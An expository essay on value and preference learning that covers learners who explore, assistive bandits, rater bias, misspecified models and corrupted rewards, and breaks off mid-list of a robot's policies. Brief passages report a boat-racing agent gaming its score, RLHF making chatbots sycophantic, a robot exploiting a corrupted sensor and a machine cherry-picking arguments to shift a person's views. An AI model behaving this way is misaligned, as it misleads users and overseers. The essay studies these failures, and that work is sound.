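Most methods for inferring values from behaviour assume that the person already knows what she likes. If she is still finding out, some of her choices are experiments, and an observer who takes them as signs of what she likes will misread them.

### A misread lunch

A woman will choose between an apple and a banana at each of her next three lunches. An apple is worth 1 to her, and a banana is worth either 1.5, with probability 0.4, or 0.5, with probability 0.6. If she can learn the banana's value by tasting it once, her best plan is to eat a banana at the first lunch and use what she learns to choose at the other two.

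An observer with the same prior sees her pick the banana. He assumes that she knows her own tastes and follows the logit rule with β = 2. Under that rule, someone who likes bananas picks one 73% of the time and someone who doesn't picks one 27% of the time, so he works out

(0.4 × 0.73) / (0.4 × 0.73 + 0.6 × 0.27) = 0.64

The right answer is 0.4, because she didn't yet know whether she liked bananas and so would have tried one either way.

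Her second lunch does depend on what she found out. The table shows how likely two observers think it is that she likes bananas. The first makes the mistake above, and the second knows that she is following the best plan for a learner.

| Lunches so far | Assumes she knows her tastes | Knows she is learning |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 0.64 | 0.4 |
| Banana, banana | 0.83 | 1 |
| Banana, apple | 0.4 | 0 |
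| Banana, apple, apple | 0.20 | 0 |

The first observer gives too much weight to the trial and too little to her later choices. If she tries a banana once and then goes back to apples, he still thinks there is a one in five chance that she likes bananas.

If each taste is right only 70% of the time, the second observer can't be certain either, but his beliefs match hers exactly because each choice reveals whether she enjoyed the previous taste. If she chooses a second banana, he infers that she enjoyed the first and raises the probability to 0.61. A third banana raises it to 0.78. If she instead chooses an apple at the second lunch, he lowers it to 0.22.

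To do this, he needs to know a lot about her, including how many lunches she has left. If he can't tell whether she is exploring, he can treat that as another unknown, as Evans and colleagues did with false beliefs. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that she already knows her tastes and chooses by the logit rule, or that she is trying the banana to find out. The first banana then raises the probability to 0.48.

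### Giving up as evidence

In 1998 Stuart Russell asked whether an observer could work out someone's reward function by watching her while she learns instead of afterwards. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, showed that for bandit problems, watching someone learn can reveal more than watching an expert. An expert who always picks the best option shows only that the others are worse. The time a learner takes to reject each option also indicates how much worse it is, because she rejects bad options sooner than mediocre ones.

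Suppose a woman has 1,000 coffees ahead of her and two cafés to choose from, and she scores each coffee from 0 to 1. She visits the cafés in turn until one café's average falls behind the other's by more than

2 × √(2 ln(1,000) / n)

where n is the number of visits to each. Then she drops it for good. The margin shrinks as she gains experience. If she drops a café after 100 visits to each, its average must have been about 0.74 lower, because one visit earlier the gap was still inside the margin. If she takes 400 visits to each, the gap was about 0.37. The observer can work this out without knowing how much she enjoyed a single coffee.

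His estimate improves with n, the number of times she tries the worse option. Guo and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee an average error much smaller than 1/√n, and that theirs comes close to this limit. Even if he could see her scores and average them, he would do little better. In simulations with two options, his squared error was inversely proportional to her *regret*, the total utility she loses by not choosing the best option every time. He learns least about the worst options, because she stops trying them first.

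The method works only if the length of her trial depends on how much she enjoys each option. If she planned from the start to visit each café 50 times and then keep the better one, her visits would show which café she preferred but not by how much. The observer also has to know her rule. If he knows its form but not how cautious she is, he can still learn relative gaps, for example that one café falls twice as far short of the best as another does.

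People rarely follow a rule this exact, but software often does. Guo and colleagues applied their method to an algorithm that searches for the best way to charge a battery, using battery lifetimes modelled on real experiments. Using only the order of the algorithm's tests, they estimated how long batteries would last under 20 charging methods, and the estimates improved as the search went on.

Research on multi-step tasks relies on similar knowledge. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer sees each version of the learner's policy (her way of acting) and looks for the reward that explains the changes between versions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) assumes that he sees only her actions but knows her updating rule and how fast she learns.

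### Assuming less about the learner

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer can learn without knowing the learner's exact rule. In their first model, they assume only that the learner's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero.

The observer can then simply predict that her best option is whatever she chose last time. Someone who acted on his predictions would repeat her choices one step late. If utilities run from 0 to 1, that person's total regret would be at most 1 more than hers, so their average regret would also shrink towards zero.

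To prove that no method can always reveal more than which option is best, the paper considers a learner who picks the same option, such as tea, from the first day and never tries another. She has no regret whether tea is the only drink she enjoys or she enjoys every drink equally, so an observer can't tell these cases apart, however long they watch.

The second model assumes that she chooses by the logit rule, using her current estimates of the utilities, and that these estimates approach the truth. Because the logit rule gives every option some chance, she never completely stops choosing the worse ones. The observer counts her choices and works backwards. With two options, and a known β, he calculates

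estimated gap = ln(times she chose A / times she chose B) / β

Suppose β is 2 and she likes bananas, so the true gap between a banana and an apple is 0.5. For her first 20 lunches she thinks a banana is worth 0.9, and then she discovers that it is worth 1.5. She picks bananas 45% of the time at first and 73% of the time afterwards. After 100 lunches, about 67% of her choices have been bananas, and the observer estimates a gap of 0.37. After 1,000 lunches, about 73% have been bananas, and he estimates 0.49. Her early choices still bias his estimate, but the bias shrinks as they become a smaller share of the total.

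The paper proves that his average error shrinks towards zero in this way, as long as hers does. If her average error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T choices, his shrinks almost as fast. The guarantee applies only once she has tried every option, and it is weak if she chooses some of them very rarely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that an observer can also reliably predict how often such a learner will choose each option once she knows her own tastes.

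The paper is purely theoretical, and both of its models make the optimistic assumption that a person eventually makes the right choices. A sensible learner may not, like the 43% of banana-lovers in the earlier example who gave up bananas for good. Someone in that group incurs a regret of 0.5 at every lunch from then on, so her average regret never shrinks to zero, and an observer who copies her last choice will always serve her apples.

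### Inferring what she believes now

An observer can also infer what a person currently believes about her utilities, rather than the true utilities. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) gives the example of someone watching a friend play slot machines. The watcher sees which machines the friend plays, but not how much each one pays out, and tries to infer how good the friend thinks each machine is.

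In their main model, the learner has an estimate μ of each option and a standard deviation σ that expresses how unsure she is of it. She chooses the option with probability

v((μ − κ) / σ)

Here v is an increasing function such as Φ, and κ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Such rules approximate *Thompson sampling*, a popular strategy in which the learner picks each option with the probability that it is the best.

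The observer reverses the formula. He can calculate σ if he knows how unsure she was at the start and how noisy each trial is, because σ then depends only on how often she has tried the option. Suppose both of those standard deviations are 1, and she has tried machine A 15 times and machine B 3 times. Her σ is then 0.25 for A and 0.5 for B. If she now chooses A 69% of the time, (μ − κ)/σ must be about 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, since Φ(0.5) is 0.69. So she thinks A is better by

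0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.37

Once she has nearly made up her mind, an observer can no longer infer her beliefs reliably. If she chose A 99% of the time, the gap would be 1.74, and at 99.9% it would be 2.32, but he would need to see hundreds of choices to tell those two percentages apart.

Even then, an observer can't tell from a single choice how likely she was to make it. Petriconi and colleagues mostly deal with this by assuming that she makes a batch of choices before she updates her beliefs, so the observer can count how often she picks each option. Their simulations used batches of 500 to 2,000 choices. That assumption could suit an algorithm that updates once a day, but a person choosing lunch updates her beliefs far more often than once every 500 meals.

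In other experiments, the learners followed different rules, including Thompson sampling itself, and the observer was given their exact choice probabilities. The observer's errors stayed limited, but the results include only runs in which the learner's behaviour was close enough to the model for the paper's theorem to apply.

A person can be wrong about what she likes, and an observer may be able to see why. If he infers that she has a low opinion of bananas and knows that every banana she has tried came from one under-ripe bunch, he can suggest that she try a riper banana.

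### Helping someone who is still learning

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study a robot that can act on what it infers about a person's preferences. In each round, the person asks for one of several options. The robot sees her request but may give her a different option. She then finds out how good that option was, but the robot doesn't, so it has to learn from her requests.

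If a person knows what she likes and only makes occasional mistakes, the robot can give her whatever she has requested most often. The robot will then make a limited number of mistakes in total, however long they interact.

The same policy can go permanently wrong when the person is still learning her preferences. Suppose she knows what apples are like, has one bad banana and asks for an apple. If the robot also settles on apples, she gets no more evidence about bananas, so she never asks for one again and the robot never serves one again. Chan and colleagues prove that this happens with nonzero probability if she always asks for the option that has been best so far.

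The robot can avoid this by exploring for her. It gives her every option from time to time, less and less often, and otherwise gives her the one she has requested most. If she is always most likely to ask for the option with the best average so far, the share of rounds in which she gets a worse option shrinks to zero. This would help the banana-lovers who gave up on bananas too early, because the robot would still bring them one occasionally.

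A person who learns poorly on her own can be easier to help than one who learns well. Suppose each option either pleases her or doesn't, and she follows a rule called *win-stay, lose-shift*. If she liked what she just had, she asks for it again, and if she didn't, she asks for something else at random. This is a poor strategy on her own, because she switches away from even her favourite after one bad experience. But the robot can tell exactly from her next request whether she liked the last thing it gave her. It then has the same information as she does and can follow the best possible strategy, even if that means giving her something other than what she asked for.

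Chan and colleagues tested this in simulations with four options and 50 rounds. Each option pleased the simulated person with a fixed probability that she didn't know at the start. They trained a neural network to act as the robot for each kind of person, then tested it with the other kinds too. The table shows how many more pleasing results she got with the robot's help than without it.

| Her strategy | Robot trained for her strategy | Robot trained for someone who knows her tastes |
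|---|---|---|
| Best so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Optimistic estimates, with random variation | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Knows her tastes, with some random choices | +1.46 | +1.46 |

With the right robot, a person using win-stay, lose-shift had a total regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unaided learner, who used the Gittins index. The Gittins learner had little to gain from help, and the robot made her slightly worse off because its training was imperfect.

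A robot that wrongly assumed the person knew her own tastes was worse than no help in four of the five cases. The exception was the learner whose choices vary a lot at random, probably because a robot that expects mistakes can smooth them out.

The same wrong assumption also misled passive observers. For three of the five learning strategies, an observer who assumed that the person knew her own tastes estimated the four probabilities less accurately after seeing five choices than before seeing any.

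Across 12 strategies, the robot did better when the person's first few choices carried more information about which option was best (the correlation with regret was −0.82). People who choose less randomly are easier to help because the robot can infer more from each choice about what they have experienced.

Modelling a person as a learner isn't enough if the robot assumes the wrong kind of learner. The robot trained with a win-stay, lose-shift learner made three of the other four kinds of learner worse off. The robot trained with the first strategy in the table helped every learner except the Gittins learner. All of these learners were simple programs, so the results don't show which robot would help real people.

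In another version, the robot decides each round whether to choose for her or let her choose. The trained robot usually began by choosing options evenly, so she could get to know them all. Then it let her choose for a while and watched, and for the last rounds it gave her what seemed to be her favourite. When Chan and colleagues trained it for someone who already knew her tastes, it skipped the first stage. Win-stay, lose-shift was less useful here, because the robot could see each of her choices only by letting her act on it.

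### Values she hasn't worked out yet

A person can find out whether she likes bananas by eating one, but she can't learn from any single experience how much she should care about animals. Some writers on AI alignment argue that a machine can't learn people's values from their behaviour if they haven't yet worked out those values for themselves.

Suppose Alice and Bob each give £100 to charity every year. Helping people is worth 1 to both of them. Bob values helping animals at exactly 0.9, while Alice thinks there is a 0.4 probability that it is worth 1.5 to her and a 0.6 probability that it is worth 0.5, which also averages 0.9. Both therefore give to people every year. If Alice would decide on 1.5 after enough reflection, a machine meant to help her should give her money to animals, but it can't learn this from her donations because they are the same as Bob's.

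The argument is right about people who have no chance to learn, but we can distinguish Alice from Bob by other choices. At the first of the three lunches, a woman who knew that a banana was worth 0.9 to her would have an apple, while a woman who was unsure would try the banana. Her choice is evidence that she doesn't yet know whether she likes bananas, not that she likes them. A conclusive answer about animals would be worth 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 1 − 1 = 0.2 per donation to Alice and nothing to Bob, so Alice would spend time reading about the question and avoid signing up to ten years of donations in advance.

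Duraj (2018), in *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, shows formally that repeated choices can distinguish someone who is gradually learning a fixed taste from someone whose utility itself changes over time, which one-off choices can't do. This works if the repeated choices include some between sets of future options. Such data can also show when a person has finished learning her taste, and which of two people learns faster. One of his examples is a student who discovers during her degree which careers appeal to her, while her beliefs about which job she will get keep changing. The method requires data on how often a person would make each choice after each possible history, and nobody has such data for moral views.

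A machine can also learn by giving Alice and Bob new information and watching how they respond. Suppose it shows them both an argument for caring more about animals, and Alice thinks such arguments support the right conclusion 70% of the time. The probability that animals matter more to her rises from 0.4 to 0.61, and helping them is now worth 1.11 on average. She changes her donation, but Bob doesn't change his. The machine has learned that Alice was unsure and that she takes such arguments seriously. It hasn't learned her final view, because there is still a 39% chance that she would settle on a value of 0.5.

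This is a good reply, but it doesn't always work. If Alice trusted the argument only 55%, helping animals would rise to just 0.95 and she would keep giving to people. Her behaviour wouldn't show that her beliefs had changed, so the machine would have to ask her about them or show her more arguments. It may also have nothing useful to show her, because nobody has made progress on the question. In that case, treating Alice like Bob does no harm for now, since giving to people is the best choice for both of them given what they know. It does harm later if the machine records 0.9 as her settled view and ignores new arguments, or commits her money for decades.

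A bigger problem is that the machine chooses what to show Alice. Suppose there are ten independent arguments, and she would trust each one 70%. Three favour caring more about animals and seven favour caring less. If she heard all ten, the probability that animals matter more to her would fall from 0.4 to about 0.02. If she heard only the three and took them for a fair sample, it would rise to 0.89. In both cases she updates her beliefs correctly on what she has heard, and a machine that only observed her reaction would treat either result as what she values. Her response is good evidence of her values only if the machine gives her a fair selection of the arguments, or tells her how it chose them so that she can allow for the selection.

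## Systematic errors and unsettled preferences

Collecting more ratings averages out random mistakes but doesn't remove a mistake that every rating shares. For example, if a machine shows Alice only the arguments that favour animals, repeating the test won't correct the result, because every repetition has the same bias. People's feedback can also be biased in one direction when nobody selects what they see.

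### More ratings with the same bias

Suppose a tea shop asks a regular customer to rate its new blend several times. She is fond of the owner, so she may be too kind to his tea, or too harsh if she is trying hard to be fair. Each rating is

rating = v + b + noise

Here v is how much better than average the tea really is for her, and b is her bias. Before the first rating, the shop's computer treats v and b as independent, each with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1 (variance is the square of the standard deviation). The noise has a variance of 4 and is independent from one rating to the next.

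Averaging many ratings removes the noise and leaves s = v + b. The computer then knows the sum exactly, but further ratings can't show how much of it is tea and how much is bias. For normal quantities, the remaining variance is

Var(v | s) = Var(v) − Cov(v, s)² / Var(s)

The covariance of v and s is 1, because b is independent of v, and the variance of s is 1 + 1 = 2. So

Var(v | s) = 1 − 1²/2 = 0.5

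The best estimate of v is s/2. If her ratings settle at 3 above average, the computer should attribute 1.5 of that to the tea and 1.5 to her bias.

After n ratings, the variance of their average is 2 + 4/n, so the remaining variance of v is 1 − 1/(2 + 4/n). As n grows, the remaining variance falls towards 0.5 but never reaches it. The table compares a computer that allows for the bias with one that assumes there is none.

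| Ratings | Variance left, allowing for bias | Variance the other computer thinks is left | Its actual squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |

The second computer's estimates improve up to the fourth rating and then get worse. With unlimited ratings, its average squared error is 1, the same as with no ratings, but it treats its estimate as certain.

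Comparing teas cancels out a bias that affects every tea equally. If the bias varies between teas, the shop needs evidence with a different bias, such as how often she orders the tea. If that evidence has its own independent bias with a variance of 1, unlimited data of both kinds would reduce the variance of v to 1/3, and m such sources would reduce it to 1/(m + 1).

### Shared biases in chatbot training

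*Rater state bias* comes from the condition raters are in when they judge. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that reward models are likely to learn this bias, because it pushes judgments in a consistent direction on certain kinds of prompt, and raters who work under the same conditions can share it. In the paper's illustration, the bias raises an answer's chance of winning a comparison from 50% to 53%. A Bradley-Terry model would score that answer ln(0.53/0.47) = 0.12 too high.

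Training a chatbot on the scores can magnify a small gap between them. In a common form of training, the ideal chatbot gives each answer its original probability multiplied by exp(score/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller λ pushes the chatbot harder towards high scores. At λ = 0.05, a gap of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring style of answer by e^2.4, or about 11. If the chatbot originally used that style half the time, it would then use it 92% of the time.

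*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses chatbots' tendency to agree with whatever the user has said. It ignores sampling noise and assumes that the reward model can fit people's preferences perfectly. Even then, if raters favour answers that agree with the user, the learned reward will still be biased towards them. A small amount of training on this reward makes the chatbot more likely to agree with users if agreeing answers score higher on average than other answers.

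One possible remedy is to give less weight to labels that are likely to be biased. The usual logit rule uses the same β for every comparison, but *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) sets β for each comparison based on a language model's estimate of how likely the label is to be biased. When the reward model scores two answers equally, a label with β = 0.1 moves the scores a tenth as much as one with β = 1. Varying β improved the learned rewards even though the language model detected biases imperfectly. Letting a language model overrule what people explicitly said risks paternalism, as the paper acknowledges. The language model also needs some idea of what people would prefer without the bias, which their behaviour alone can't provide.

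### The woman who wants the opposite

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) suppose that an observer already knows what a person would do in every possible situation. The observer wants to split this behaviour into a reward function R, which represents the person's values, and a *planner* p, which is the rule that turns those values into actions. Applying the planner to the reward function, written p(R), must produce the person's behaviour.

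Take the woman who walks past one café to reach another. At least four explanations fit everything she does:

| | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | The far café's coffee | Mostly picks what she wants, with some human errors |
| Perverse | To avoid that coffee | Does the reverse of what a sensible person with her values would do |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows a fixed list of actions |
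| Circular | To do exactly what she does | Always picks what she wants |

The perverse explanation reverses both her values and her planner, so the two reversals cancel out. If the observer starts by thinking the sensible and perverse explanations are equally likely, he will still think so after a million walks, because each walk is equally likely under both. Watching her in new towns wouldn't help, since the explanations agree there too.

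Any reward function fits her behaviour, given a suitable planner. A machine meant to serve her therefore has no safe plan, because whatever it does, its loss under at least one reward function would be half the worst possible loss.

Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes the explanation out, and argue that it doesn't help:

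1. The perverse explanation needs the program for the sensible one plus two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple.
2. Every explanation contains enough information to work out her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The indifferent and circular explanations are little more than this description, so they are among the simplest.
3. The sensible explanation also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how bad each one is, which takes many more details.

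A preference for simpler explanations therefore favours those in which she wants nothing or wants whatever she does. The first two steps hold for any programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. The third is only a conjecture, which the pair support with examples.

### Adding assumptions

Nobody believes the perverse explanation, and an observer who gives it a probability of one in a million can keep that estimate. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. They call such beliefs *normative assumptions* and point out that people must share many of them, since people often agree about when someone is being irrational. Their argument shows that these assumptions can't come from observation alone.

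More reasonable explanations of behavior are harder to rule out. When Alice sets out for the vegetarian café and ends up buying a doughnut, she may have given in to temptation, or she may really prefer doughnuts, and we can't determine which just by assuming that people aren't perverse.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests assuming *resource rationality*, meaning that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. This makes the perverse woman implausible, because she would have to find the best option in order to avoid it. It also gives more weight to choices people thought about longer, so Alice's plan might count for more than her decision at the shop door. But a quick choice can also mean that little was at stake, and the observer would have to judge how much effort thinking takes Alice.

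He could also ask her. Suppose the probability that she says she regrets the doughnut is 0.8 if she was tempted and 0.2 if she prefers doughnuts. If she says it, the odds that she was tempted rise by a factor of 4. He has to assume that she usually means what she says, since her words are also behaviour and a perverse speaker would say the same thing. But this is a weak assumption, and it lets him separate explanations that he can't tell apart by watching her walk.

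*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) recommends that developers deliberately vary the features of answers when collecting preference data, and ask people to give reasons for their choices. Developers usually take whatever prompts users happen to write, so the features that people care about can be mixed up with features that merely occur alongside them.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) applies a similar idea to people who learn in a biased way. It objects that research on imperfect demonstrators usually treats their errors as temporary, when some biases persist. In *confirmation bias*, for example, people may learn more from good results than from bad ones. Suppose a café pleases Ann half the time, and a good coffee shifts her opinion three times as strongly as a bad one. Her estimate of how often it pleases her settles around

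(3 × 0.5) / (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.75

Beth learns without bias, and her café actually pleases her 75% of the time. An observer who sees only how often each woman visits can't tell them apart. But if he could serve both women good coffee exactly half the time, Ann's estimate would stay at 0.75 and Beth's would fall to 0.5. To diagnose bias, the paper adapts methods that were designed to mislead a learner by tampering with its rewards.

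### How much a wrong model matters

Any assumptions an observer adds will be partly false, so his model of the person will be *misspecified*. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares observers who know how a simulated person is irrational with observers who assume the logit rule for everyone. Wrongly assuming the logit rule made inferences about the person's preferences worse by far more than changing the kind of irrationality did. For example, a walker who looks only four steps ahead may head for a small reward because she can't see a larger one further away. An observer using the logit rule concludes that the distant reward isn't much better.

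*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that a robot with the wrong model of someone's options can infer the opposite of what they prefer. Suppose a woman wants the best wine she can get, but the shop has only a £5 bottle and a £6 bottle left, so she takes the £6 one. If the robot's model says her options ranged from £6 to £50, it will infer that she likes cheap wine.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, in the worst case, a nearly correct model of a person can lead to badly wrong inferred values. It considers people who choose from a continuous range, such as how far to turn a wheel, and an observer who picks the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable. For any set of recordings, there could be a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the observer's model, but for whom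 the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. This person is strongly drawn to the exact angles recorded, but in bands so narrow that they barely affect the person's overall behaviour.

Such a person is contrived, and they prove a more encouraging result when both the person and the model are *strongly log-concave*. Roughly, as the assumed reward moves away from the one that fits best, the probability of what she did has to fall faster and faster, at a rate of at least c. Then

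average squared error ≤ (2/c) × KL

where KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how badly the model predicts her actions. It is zero when the model is exactly right.

Suppose the woman values the far café at 3, the near one at 1 and the extra walk at −1. The observer knows that β is 1 and that the far café is worth between 1 and 3 to her. At her true values, his model predicts that she will go to the far café 73% of the time. But she has a habit of stopping at the first café she sees, which lowers the far café's score by 0.15, so she goes there only 70% of the time. Here c is about 0.18 and the divergence is 0.0023, so his typical error can't exceed about 0.16. With plenty of data, he would infer that the far café is worth 2.85 to her instead of 3.

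Hong and colleagues also tested this on small simulated mazes and a spacecraft-landing game. The simulated players had false beliefs about how their actions worked, were short-sighted or were still learning. In each case, the inferred reward was close to the true one when the observer's model of the player was close to how the player actually behaved. They then collected games from ten people, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity, and trained a program to imitate the group. The closer the observer's model was to this program, the smaller the error in the inferred reward.

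These tests were easier than inferring a person's values because the observer had to find only one number, such as the position of the landing pad. The guarantee can also be too loose to be useful. With five possible moves, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the formula allows a divergence of up to 9, but an observer who assumed that the player moved completely at random would have a divergence of at most 1.6.

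Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a bleaker conclusion. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all ways of acting identically and 0.5 means that they are almost unrelated. If the observer is even slightly wrong about how much someone discounts the future, or about what her actions lead to, the standard models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5.

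This can happen because large costs and benefits may almost cancel out. Suppose a course costs a student 90 this year and benefits her next year, and she counts next year's rewards at 0.90 of their value. The benefit is 100.56, so the course is worth 0.5 to her overall. The observer infers the 0.5 correctly from how often she makes such choices, but he thinks her discount factor is 0.91. He therefore puts the benefit at 90.5/0.91 = 99.45, an error of about 1%. At her real discount factor, his figures make the course worth

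−90 + 0.90 × 99.45 = −0.49

so they now imply that she shouldn't take it.

A wrong β, however, does no harm by this measure, because it multiplies all her rewards by the same number and leaves her ranking unchanged. It could still matter when a machine combines her rewards with someone else's, because of the scale problem.

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error as the numerical difference between two reward functions, because two functions with tiny values can be very close and still rank everything in opposite orders. They also object that nobody knows how often strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues themselves describe a simple navigation task where it fails.

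But Skalse and Abate's results cover every possible reward function, including those where huge amounts nearly cancel. They suggest that a narrower set of functions might allow better guarantees, provided it includes the true one. A slightly wrong model probably matters less when an observer wants to know how much someone likes coffee than when the observer wants to know whether she should spend years on a degree.

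### Corrupted rewards

A machine can also receive false information about the reward itself. In one boat-racing game, a program learned to score highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, although it lost every race. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies machines whose observed reward differs from the true reward in some situations.

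Without limits on this corruption, the machine can't learn what is good. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and an observed reward of r could mean that the true reward is r, or that it is 1 − r and was reported in reverse. The perverse explanation involves the same kind of reversal, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result about half the worst possible loss comes from this work.

Everitt and colleagues then assume that at most q situations are corrupt. Even a machine that uses Bayes' rule to infer the true reward can fail badly if it observes each situation's reward only from inside that situation. For example, standing in the shower might damage a household robot's sensor and produce a perfect score, and nothing the robot observes elsewhere would contradict that score. If 100 situations might be corrupt, the average loss per step can reach 0.99.

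Richer feedback can solve this. The machine can learn the true reward of every situation if it gets information about each one either from a place known to be safe or from more than 2q different places, where q is the maximum number of places that distort what it sees. If q is two, reports from five places are enough, because at least three are correct and agree. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. Careful human evaluations and stories about many situations can meet this condition. Observing a person's actions often can't, because actions mainly show the value of situations the person can reach from where she is.

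The proof assumes that errors depend on where the machine is, not on what it asks about. This assumption fits a broken sensor better than a biased person. The customer who flatters the tea shop's owner may do so in the shop, at home and on the phone, so most of her reports can be wrong. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that human irrationality probably needs different assumptions.

If better feedback isn't available, a machine can use *quantilisation*, which means choosing at random among the options that score above some threshold instead of picking the highest-scoring one. Suppose one of 1,000 situations is corrupt and at least 32 score above 0.968. A random choice among those 32 has a true reward of at least 0.968 × 31/32 = 0.94 on average, so the loss is at most about 0.06. The method is much less useful when good options are as rare as corrupt ones.

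### When no feedback is fully trusted

All of these remedies depend on trusting something, such as a safe place or a majority of reports. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Abram Demski asks how a machine could learn if all feedback were open to doubt. He thinks being uncertain about values isn't enough, because the machine still needs a rule for learning from feedback, and that rule may be wrong. If it learns the rule from further feedback, it needs another rule for learning from that feedback.

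Demski wants a system that can learn at all of these levels at once and reinterpret earlier feedback. Suppose the tea shop's customer says, "I've been too kind to his blends." She is talking about her ratings, so the computer should reinterpret all of them. If her estimate of her own bias has an error variance of 0.25, the remaining variance of v falls from 0.5 to 0.17. People could also correct how the system reasons, for example by telling it not to treat silence as approval.

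People can give feedback at only a few levels, so the system would have to generalise what it learns at one level to others. Demski says it is unclear how the system should update its beliefs, because a hypothesis about how to judge hypotheses would also apply to itself. His early design used quantilisation at every level, but it fixed the meaning of each piece of feedback as soon as the feedback arrived.

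He offers a list of requirements, which doesn't remove the need for starting assumptions. A system free to reinterpret everything could interpret "stop" as "carry on" unless it began with good reason to assume that people mean what they say.

### Preferences made up on the spot

Even a perfect method for removing bias works only if there is a true value to recover. Some experiments suggest that people work out what they prefer only when they are asked. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2004 study by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine.

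Suppose a woman is shown a two-digit number and then offers $10 for a box of chocolates, plus 20 cents times the number. She offers $12 after seeing 10 and $28 after seeing 90. An experimenter can measure the 20-cent effect as precisely as he likes by showing her different numbers. But he can't tell which offer reflects what the chocolates are worth to her, because he has no way to know which number, if any, leaves her judgment unaffected. She may have a true value that the number distorts, or she may have had no value in mind until he asked.

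Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a 1983 study in which the order of questions changed how people assessed their own values. In a 1974 study of the Allais paradox, people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. The 1974 study is weaker evidence than the 1983 study that people make up their preferences on the spot, since people who change their minds after a good argument may be learning something.

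Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are "constructed, not basic". On their view, people build preferences out of reasons and values, such as health or honesty. They propose that decisions have three stages:

1. *Evaluate.* She judges each option separately by each value that matters to her.
2. *Commensurate.* She weighs these judgments against each other, as far as she can.
3. *Decide.* She acts on whatever ranking results.

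A model that records only a person's preferences leaves out the reasons behind them. Suppose two people always choose an apple over a cake, one for her health and the other because apples are cheaper. If the cake were free, their choices would differ, because only the first would still have her reason to choose the apple. A model that had learned their reasons could predict this.

The second stage may also fail to produce a complete ranking. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and security in a country without political freedom may be unable to say that either is better, or that they are equally good. A utility function would still rank one above the other or score them equally. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that learning a reward function suits narrow tasks where people are willing to make such trade-offs, and that broader AI systems should follow standards appropriate to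 their role.

### The case for a fixed θ

People can be wrong about a value that exists, so unstable answers don't prove that there is nothing to find. A woman who has never tasted a banana might answer differently depending on how somebody phrases the question, but there is still a fact about whether she would enjoy one. We can expect people with little information about θ to rely on whatever cues they have. This doesn't fully explain the experiment with social security numbers, because a careful reasoner would know that the digits are irrelevant.

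θ could also represent something other than a preference stored in her head, such as the weights she gives to health and cost. Those weights might stay the same while the preferences she builds from them vary with the situation. Or θ could represent what she would choose after more thought. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves favour linking preferences to how people would act if they were more thoughtful and better informed.

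The model is also practical. A list of all her comparisons between possible futures would be impossibly long, but a utility function is compact and, unlike a list, covers cases she has never considered. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this, but they treat utility functions as approximations at best. If she can't compare two options, a machine can keep several utility functions and apply the unanimity rule.

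Experiments can partly test how well a fixed θ fits. If people who saw different numbers make similar offers for the chocolates once they have eaten a few, a fixed value describes them well. If people with similar values hear the same arguments about emigrating in different orders, and still reach opposite conclusions after months of thought, then reflection does not lead to a single answer that a machine could predict. The machine's uncertainty about what they would choose should then stay wide, however much data it has.

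## Acting, asking and deferring while values stay uncertain

Even a machine that has learned a lot about someone usually has to act before it knows exactly what she wants. Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to tidy a woman's desk. It assigns a probability of 0.7 to her liking this, in which case tidying is worth +1 to her. Otherwise the piles on it are her filing system, and tidying is worth −1. Leaving the desk alone is worth 0.

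### Four policies for one desk

The robot has at least four ways to handle its doubt:

1. *Act on the average.* Tidying is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, so the robot tidies.
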